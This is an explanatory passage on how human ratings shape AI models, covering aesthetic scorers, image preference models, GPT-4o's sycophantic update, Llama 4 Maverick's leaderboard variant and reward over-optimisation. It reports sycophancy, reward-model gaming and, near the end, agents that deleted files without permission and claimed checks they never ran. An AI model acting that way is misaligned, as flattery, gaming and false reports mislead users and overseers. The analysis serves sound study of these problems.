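The contest voters also judged how good a photograph was for a particular theme, such as skyscapes, which is not what the predictor is supposed to measure. Their votes are therefore comparable only within a contest. The AVA paper reports that photographs in contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A model trained on the raw scores can learn to rate frightening pictures lower, even though voters compared them only with other frightening pictures.

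Averaging removes more information. Suppose half the voters give one photograph a 10 and half give it a 1, while another photograph gets equal numbers of 5s and 6s. Both average 5.5, so the predictor learns to give them the same score. AVA's creators kept the full spread of votes for each photograph and found that the ones voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. Unlike Borda count, an average reflects how strongly people feel, but here it hides that half the voters loved the first photograph.

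### Decisions made by eye

Schuhmann tried several networks, and some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately than the weighted sum. He chose the weighted sum because he thought it gave the most appealing results when ranking LAION's images. In the video he also cites his own taste as the reason for using each dataset once, rather than repeating some to give them more influence. AVA therefore counted for nearly ten times as much as LAION-Logos. LAION judged from samples that images scoring above 5 were the good part of the collection, and Stable Diffusion's training images had the same cut-off.

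Taylor and colleagues conclude that Schuhmann designed the predictor to suit his own taste. That fairly describes these decisions, but the predictor's weights came from other people's ratings. The networks he rejected were only slightly more accurate, so they may have ranked most images in much the same order. Running them and the predictor on the same images would show how much his choice mattered.

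Schuhmann seems to have regarded the predictor as a first attempt. He encouraged others to try different networks and larger datasets, and asked for volunteers to prepare the training data again because he could no longer find the code for it. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

### Which art scores well

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more: 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. These are the results for some of the museum's departments:

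| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
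| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

They also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. These are mostly works by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

| Style | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% |
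| Romanticism | 5.87 | 5.3% |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 0.1% |
| Abstract expressionism | 4.96 | 0% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the WikiArt images but 73% of those scoring 6.5 or more. Many of the high-scoring cityscapes are by two French painters, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Of their 384 pictures, 376 scored at least 6.5. If WikiArt classes all their pictures as cityscapes, only about 4% of the other cityscapes scored that high, which is similar to the rates for landscapes and portraits. One of 762 works by Picasso reached 6.5, and none of the 479 by Dalí did.

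### Culture, medium or realism

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white western taste. They attribute the high scores of Japanese prints to a long western fascination with eastern art. That may be right, but the theory can then explain both high and low scores for non-western art, so it needs a separate test. The evidence for Japanese art is also narrow, because two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the top 177 works.

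The scores for western objects count against the cultural reading. Greek and Roman art has long been central to the western tradition, yet it has the lowest median score in the museum. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. None of the top 177 images comes from the African collection, but this is unsurprising. If its images reached 6.5 as often as those of European sculpture, the expected number of African images in the top 177 would be 0.2.

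The medium of the artworks could explain much of this gap. A painting fills the frame with a scene, whereas a museum usually photographs a vase or a mask alone against a plain background. When the predictor scores a Greek vase, it is scoring a catalogue photograph. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may account for part of the gap.

They also suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, which would make sense for a model trained mostly on photographs, but their own results only partly fit this. At the Met, 21% of European paintings scored 6 or more, compared with 8% of photographs. Woodblock prints are flat and stylised, and Impressionist paintings did as well as Realist ones. Dalí painted many of his dream scenes in minute detail, but his median was only 5.17. Attractive views of familiar subjects seem to score well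 whether or not they look like photographs.

The best evidence for a cultural effect may come from the Asian Art department. It also has Chinese and Indian paintings, many of them flat and figurative, but all the works that reached 6.5 were by western or Japanese artists. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Chinese ink paintings often have little colour.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare works that differ in culture but are otherwise similar. The Met's records include medium and culture, so they could compare Persian book paintings with medieval European ones, Chinese ink landscapes with European ink drawings, and African carvings with European carvings photographed in the same way. They could also fit a regression that predicts the score from medium, subject, colour, background and culture. If culture still made a difference with the other features held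 fixed, the case for western taste as the explanation would be much stronger.

If the difference disappeared, the filter would still affect cultures unequally. A cut-off that removes most pictures of carved objects removes a larger share of the art of a culture that mainly carved than of one that mainly painted. An image generator trained on the remaining pictures would learn from fewer examples of the carvers' work, whatever the reason for the low scores.

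### Women, men and LGBTQ+ people in captions

Taylor and colleagues also examined the 1.2 billion web images that scored at least 4.5, comparing the captions of those above and below 6.5. They measured whether a word was more common than expected among the top images:

PMI = log [P(word in a top image's caption) / P(word in any caption)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the word is equally common in both sets, positive if it is more common among top images, and negative if it is less common among them.

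"Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 top captions. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common among top images than expected. "Gay" appeared in 102 top captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none. The estimates for the rarer terms are unreliable because the counts are so low.

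Captions also reveal only what someone chose to write. The caption for a picture of two men may not mention that they are a couple, and "white" may describe a dress. The top images come disproportionately from sites where artists and photographers share or sell their work, and people on those sites may name pictures differently. To rule this out, researchers could compare images from the same website or label the people in the pictures directly instead of relying on captions.

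One developer's experience suggests that the pattern extends beyond the captions. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes Krea, which makes image generators, as finding the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds" and overly soft textures. All of these are common in portrait photography, so the contest photographs may be the source.

Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the male gaze, a term from art criticism for showing women in ways that please a male viewer. But a count of captions can't show how the women are depicted. The WikiArt results also give little support to this reading, because only three of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or more, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

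### Models trained on choices between images

Newer image preference models learn from comparisons between generated pictures. PickScore uses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset from a web app where anonymous users type a prompt and choose the picture they prefer. HPS (Human Preference Score) uses HPDv2, in which annotators ranked groups of pictures. Both models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender preferences from these datasets through the models to videos. They looked at pairs of pictures that showed a man and a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, annotators preferred the man in 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users preferred the woman in 11 of 18, but chance alone would put the woman ahead in at least 11 about a quarter of the time.

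The researchers then had the models score pictures of men and women for captions that gave the person's ethnicity and activity but not their gender. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher on average. PickScore scored women 0.12 higher, but CLIP already scored them 0.07 higher. HPSv2.0 is therefore the clearer case of a model acquiring a preference from its raters.

Finally, they used each model as a reward to train a video generator, and gave the generator prompts of the same kind:

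| Reward model | Men among the people shown |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| HPSv2.1, trained on unpublished data | 61% |

PickScore's slight preference for women changed the videos considerably because training applied it repeatedly. Cai and colleagues also built a reward model from pairs in which they themselves had always labelled the woman as the winner. That model reduced the share of men to 65%.

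In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used preference models to improve single pictures. They repeatedly adjusted the random noise a generator starts from to raise the picture's score. With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The LAION predictor produced a similar gap with one of the three generators. Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so some may have wanted sexual images. Their choices would have trained PickScore to score such images highly even when a user asks for a woman holding a phone.

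The same method changed people's apparent race. The prompts didn't mention race, but the researchers chose starting points that produced people of different races. After they raised the HPS score, a classifier labelled 89% of the pictures that had originally shown non-White people as White. With CLIP alone as the score, the figure was 36%, so some of the shift may come from CLIP, the model HPS was built on.

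The two audits differ on which race HPS favours. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest, even for negative words such as "dishonest", whereas Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 favoured White people least of seven groups. The audits used different prompts and different sets of generated pictures.

Tests on generated faces can be misleading. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested the LAION predictor by lightening and darkening the skin in individual pictures. On generated faces, the predictor strongly favoured darker skin, but on photographs of 210 real people, it scored the original above both the lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin had a similar effect, so the predictor was probably reacting to the alteration itself. Xu's test doesn't settle the dispute about HPS, because race involves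 more than skin tone.

### Pictures that are meant to be unattractive

Artists sometimes want an image to be harsh, blurred or frightening. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add qualities that raters usually dislike. Image generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered version. The preference models had to pick the picture that better matched the altered version. Another AI model's choice counted as correct, and its judgments agreed closely with people's.

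| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

CLIP's result shows that the altered captions weren't too difficult to follow. HPSv3, released in 2025, usually chose the more conventional picture even though the caption described the other one. When the caption described an angry face, HPSv3 chose correctly only 19% of the time.

The instructions to raters may explain part of the difference. Pick-a-Pic's users knew what they had asked for, while HPDv2's annotators were told to put an image's quality ahead of how well it matched the prompt. HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. These rules remove careless votes, but they also remove most of the evidence that people's tastes differ.

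Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 photographs from AVA with deliberate blur, grain and similar effects, and generated a picture of the same subject without the effect for each one. Although the prompt had asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, below the pictures from most current generators.

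Guo and colleagues accept that these models do what their developers intended, and that a generator may reasonably produce conventionally attractive pictures by default. They object when the generator still produces such pictures after the user has asked for something else.

Developers can also write a preference into the system themselves. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on a recent image generator, describes one reward for matching the prompt, another for general visual quality and a third for portraits. The portrait reward promotes "facial attractiveness", along with realistic skin and hair. Raters' choices can affect which faces count as attractive, but the developers had already decided that a good portrait should have an attractive face.

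## Products tuned to their users' approval: GPT-4o and Llama 4 in April 2025

An image generator trained on a preference model's scores can drift towards pictures that most raters find attractive. A chatbot trained on approval can similarly drift towards answers that please the reader. Two companies ran into trouble with such chatbots in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena rating from a different version from the one it had released.

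### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out the update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

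OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A user who clicks one is judging a single answer to their own question, usually without another answer to compare it to. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode but did not say in either what share of users click or how it turned clicks into a reward.

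The two accounts differ on how much this feedback was to blame. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, published later that week, it blamed a combination of changes. The update had also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations and had brought in fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so broadly.

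A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, and the new thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. The candid answer still scores higher overall, by 0.2. Suppose a second change, made alone, cuts the main signal's lead to 0.3, which also leaves the candid answer ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training makes it increasingly likely. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

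### Why testing did not stop it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety tests, has experienced staff try the model, and runs an A/B test that compares a small group using the new version with people using the old one. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no launch test for it. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

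The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and how much people used the product, which is much the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded. The expert testers had a better chance of catching it, since part of their job was to judge the model against the company's principles.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. In its first account, it had promised to change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let users choose among several default personalities. That choice helps when users differ in taste, but it doesn't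 help someone who enjoys flattery and is harmed by it.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, earlier the same month. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put the variant second on the site's leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). People who tried the released model elsewhere reported much weaker performance.

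LMArena (now called Arena) then published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the gap in rank exaggerates the gap in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th on an index of general capability, out of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

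Arena's style control setting adjusts the ratings for length and formatting. With this setting on, the variant fell only from second to fifth, so voters must also have liked something else about its answers. Tone is a likely explanation. Arena later had a language model label the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it adjusted for tone and emojis as well as style, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking. These are correlations, and positive answers may also be better in other ways.

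Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven reports on services that had not yet set the model up properly, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. Neither point addresses the complaint that the ranked model was different from the released one. When asked about that, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, according to *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* by the German news site heise online. The article adds that Meta had labelled the variant as experimental and that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Arena said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its policies.

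### Private tests and training on Arena's votes

Maverick's variant was one of many. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of two million Arena contests and 243 models, counted 27 private Meta models on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 launch. A developer could test many versions anonymously, see their scores, release the best and leave the other results unpublished. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after finding that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.

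Picking the best of many versions raises a score in two ways, one of which is luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a margin of error of 27 points, similar to what Arena reports for one Cohere model. On average, the highest-scoring variant will look about 28 points better than it is. On Arena's scale, that would make its win rate against an equally good model appear to be 54% instead of 50%.

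Arena replied that the advantage from luck disappears as new visitors vote. It put that advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which adds less than two percentage points to the chance of winning an even contest. It also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI in the first months of 2025.

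Fresh votes address the problem of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits the visitors' tastes. If visitors prefer one of the 27 variants for that reason, new visitors will probably prefer it too. Arena regards such a gain as a real improvement in the model, and says that helping developers find their best version is good. How much the gain benefits anyone else depends on how far they share the visitors' tastes. Willison objected that Arena's first public response did not address this point, and that letting companies discard their lower scores encourages them to game the system.

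Developers can also train on the votes, because Arena shares data with the companies whose models take part. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In the paper's experiment, a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the share of Arena data in its training mix went from 0 to 70%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what human visitors would have preferred.

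More recent evidence does come from human votes, though on images. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on five million of its own votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live image leaderboard. Training on past votes can evidently help a model win new ones, though the criteria may have contributed to this result.

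### Over-optimising an imperfect copy

A preference model predicts its raters' judgments imperfectly. It gives some answers a high score because people would like them, and others by mistake. The harder a developer searches for high scores, the more of these mistakes turn up. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen even if the raters' judgment is faultless.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large preference model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller preference models on about 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the large model. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller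 model's score kept rising.

For best-of-N sampling, the true gain followed the formula

true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the chatbot's answers from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N sampling equals log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the preference model. The gain peaks when d is α/2β and has gone by the time d is twice that. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

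| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the formula d(α − β log d) instead.

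Random error in the scores can't fully explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so the chatbot improves more slowly than its scores rise, but it never gets worse. For true quality to fall, the errors must take some other form. For instance, they may be much larger for strange answers, which become more common as the chatbot moves away from the answers its raters saw.

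The usual remedy is the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not produce better answers at a given distance d, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Larger preference models and more training data did help. Dropping the separate preference model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the answers.

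How much optimisation a given number of votes can support is the subject of newer work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They derive the formula from a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random answers improves very slowly as their number grows. They tested the formula with questions from Arena's visitors, up to 300,000 comparisons and, again, a large preference model in place of people. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

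If the number of votes limits the gain, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M. Allowing less wastes some of the votes, while allowing more risks over-optimising.

### When users do like the flattery

In all these experiments, the large preference model's verdict is correct by definition, so only the copy can be wrong. But a chatbot can also become sycophantic because the copy is accurate. If users prefer a flattering answer when they judge it alone, even a perfect preference model will teach the chatbot to flatter them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode similarly defines a sycophantic model as one that exploits quirks in the people who evaluate it.

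Maverick's ranking fits this second explanation. Visitors to Arena read the variant's answers and voted for them, so its high rank can't have come from errors in a preference model about what they like. Meta may well have used such a model in training, but if so, it moved the variant towards answers that the visitors did prefer.

The GPT-4o case is less clear. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, which suggests that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had captured something they wanted. But few users took part, and an average can hide conversations in which the answer was awful. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a supportive reply to a bad plan can do harm. A developer could test whether the reward matched users' preferences by asking them to compare answers from both versions, then asking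 the same people again some weeks later. If they rejected the flattering answers straight away, the reward was inaccurate. If they chose those answers at first and regretted it later, the reward was accurate but the developer had asked for their ratings too soon.

More votes and less optimisation help when the preference model misrepresents what users like. But if users do like being flattered, more votes only train the language model to flatter them more skilfully, and the developer needs another kind of evidence, such as long-term satisfaction or whether the advice turned out well.

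Voters' choices can also reflect preferences that no developer would want to copy. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests between two models. Arena reports in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. A preference model trained on the raw votes could learn the preference for the same company by recognising that company's style.

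### Changes since 2025

Later versions of ChatGPT had mixed results in the r/AmItheAsshole tests described earlier. GPT-5 was more consistent in its verdicts than GPT-4o, but ChatGPT-5.3 was the most sycophantic of the four consumer chatbots.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. It had originally planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten models at once. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 30 April version of Arena's policy, lets a company publish a score shortly before a model's release only if the company confirms in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Under that rule, Meta could not have launched Maverick with the variant's rating.

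The site has also changed how it chooses models for contests. Under its September 2025 policy, models with higher scores appeared more often (LMArena, 2025). The 2026 policy gives models a roughly equal chance of appearing, with exceptions such as new and leading models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* had also called for Arena to publish every private result and to limit each company to a few private models at a time, perhaps three. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has neither rule. Developers can still test several anonymous versions, see the results privately, withdraw a model and receive users' conversations to help improve the next one. The policy stops a company from advertising one model with another's score, but the company can still tune the model it releases to please Arena's visitors.

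Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files, partly on what happens during the work rather than on votes alone. The signals it uses include whether users download the files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 real sessions with 27 models. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had never performed, and a user who believed such a claim might well have voted for the answer.

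## Experiments that change the raters or the starting model

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, and Reddit and LMArena differ in their questions and answers as well as their voters, so neither case isolates the raters' influence. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on votes from three websites, but the topics changed along with the voters. Better evidence comes from experiments that change either the raters or the base model and keep everything else as similar as possible.

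### Ratings from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the answer blamed their upbringing and education. The chatbot had no safety training. The team sometimes gave it no instruction and sometimes told it to promote equality or to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Its answers therefore ranged from kind to vicious.

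Each participant rated five answers, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. They said how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. These are the differences between groups that were statistically significant:

| Quality | Groups compared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men against women | 0.82 |
| Stereotypical bias | Men against women | 0.79 |
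| Emotional awareness | Conservatives against liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotional awareness | Black against White participants | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives against liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity | Black against White participants | 1.58 |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | 0.59 |

An odds ratio compares the odds that each group gives a higher rating, with the other measured traits held fixed. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, a ratio of 0.82 means about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree. A ratio of 1.44 would raise 50% to about 59%. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

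Members of the same group often disagreed. The team measured their agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White participants, 0.38 for both men and women, 0.39 for liberals and 0.44 for Black participants. A rater's sex or politics therefore poorly predicts how that person will rate a particular answer.

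### What the trained chatbots learned

Ali and colleagues then used DPO, without a separate preference model, to train chatbots on one group's ratings at a time. They repeated each comparison with seven open language models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

GPT-4o-mini gave each of the finished chatbots' answers a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and marked whether the answer was emotionally aware. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 0.049, or about five in every hundred. Training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised that share by 0.046. All three differences were small but statistically significant.

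These results show that changing the raters can change the chatbot, but not that each chatbot acquired its raters' tastes. Showing that would require the groups to rate the finished chatbots, but only GPT-4o-mini rated them. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them, but the experts and GPT-4o-mini may have applied a standard that some participants would reject. GPT-4o-mini could give a lower score to a chatbot trained on Black participants' ratings even if Black participants preferred that chatbot.

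The groups' average ratings don't explain the differences between the chatbots either. Black participants tended to give higher ratings for emotional awareness, but DPO learns from which of two answers people rated higher. If a group gave every answer one extra point, the order would stay the same, except where answers tied at the top of the scale. So the groups must have ranked the answers differently or rated different answers.

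Some of the measured effect could come from which answers each group happened to see. With five ratings each, the 138 Black participants can have covered at most 690 of the 1,761 answers. Ali and colleagues report equal numbers of ratings for the groups but don't report that the groups rated the same answers. The random draw prevents a systematic difference in the answers each group saw, but with so few ratings, a chance difference could remain.

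### Choice of raters against choice of method

The team also varied how it collected, combined and used the ratings:

| Change in training | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
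| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | Toxicity | −0.139 |

Only the toxicity rows are directly comparable, because emotional awareness was a yes-or-no judgment. In those rows, combining ratings differently had more than twice the effect of replacing men with women. The choice of rating scale mattered about as much as the raters' sex. But the team made the two-point ratings by converting participants' five-point ratings and discarding the neutral ones, so that version also had less data.

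Majority voting loses information about disagreement, as in the example of the forum with the joke, and here it also led to a smaller reduction in toxicity. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained chatbots, while training on only the most common rating for each answer lowered it by 0.158. The reduction was about 53% larger with every rating kept.

Keeping every rating also gave the chatbots more training data, since each answer had about three raters, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers averaged each answer's ratings, the chatbots had one label per answer, as with majority voting, yet toxicity fell by 0.229, almost as much as with all the ratings.

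A small example suggests why averaging did so much better. Suppose two of three raters strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and the third strongly agrees, giving ratings of 1, 1 and 5. Another answer gets 1, 1 and 1. Majority voting gives both answers a 1, so they count as equally harmless. Averaging and rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 1, so one rater's objection is enough to make the second answer preferable.

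With so few raters, there is often no majority. If three people give ratings of 1, 3 and 4, the team's rule picks one of those ratings at random. This probably explains why majority voting did little better than using one rater's judgment for each answer, which lowered toxicity by 0.146.

Training only on answers that all raters agreed about did worst, with a reduction of 0.039. But raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left only about 260 for training. The small amount of data could explain the poor result as much as the absence of disagreement.

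Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make chatbots safer, and their results support this for toxicity. However, averaging gives the minority some weight without recording that anyone disagreed, and lower toxicity does not mean that the dissenting raters got the answers they wanted. A rater who found a blunt answer acceptable might dislike the chatbot that became most polite.

### Do a group's preferences spread?

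Raters judge particular answers, but a chatbot trained on their judgments will answer many other kinds of questions. If people who like gentle answers about relationships also tend to hold certain political opinions, a chatbot could in principle pick up those opinions along with the gentleness. Ali and colleagues tested a narrow version of this by scoring chatbots trained on toxicity ratings for emotional awareness, and vice versa. Chatbots trained on men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on women's. Among chatbots trained on emotional awareness ratings, the raters' politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity.

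Chatbots trained on everybody's toxicity ratings did improve in emotional awareness, gaining 0.068, compared with 0.083 for those trained on ratings of emotional awareness. Since the two qualities are related, the differences between groups may also have carried over from one to the other, but by too little to detect. Every prompt concerned gender, so the experiment can't show whether a group's preferences would affect answers about other topics.

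Data from PRISM, one of the recruited panels that Movva and colleagues compared, would allow a wider test. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about themselves and their values, and 1,396 of them then talked with language models. The researchers asked each participant to hold two ordinary conversations about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values and two about something controversial. A researcher could train models on each country's ratings of the ordinary conversations and compare the models' answers on contested subjects with national opinion surveys.

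If the models showed no trace of their raters' national opinions, there would be at least two possible explanations. The raters' opinions may not affect how they judge a recipe or a travel plan, or the ratings may reflect those opinions too weakly to change the opinions a language model learned in earlier training. The second explanation is more likely when each country supplies only a few hundred ratings.

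### How the sample can change the winner

PRISM links every rating to a participant's profile, so researchers can also choose a new sample from the same ratings and recalculate which chatbot scores higher. In an invented example, one group gives chatbot A an average of 80 points and chatbot B 70, while another group gives A 50 and B 65. If 80% of the sample comes from the first group, A leads by 74 to 69. If the groups are equally large, B leads by 67.5 to 65, even though no one's opinion has changed.

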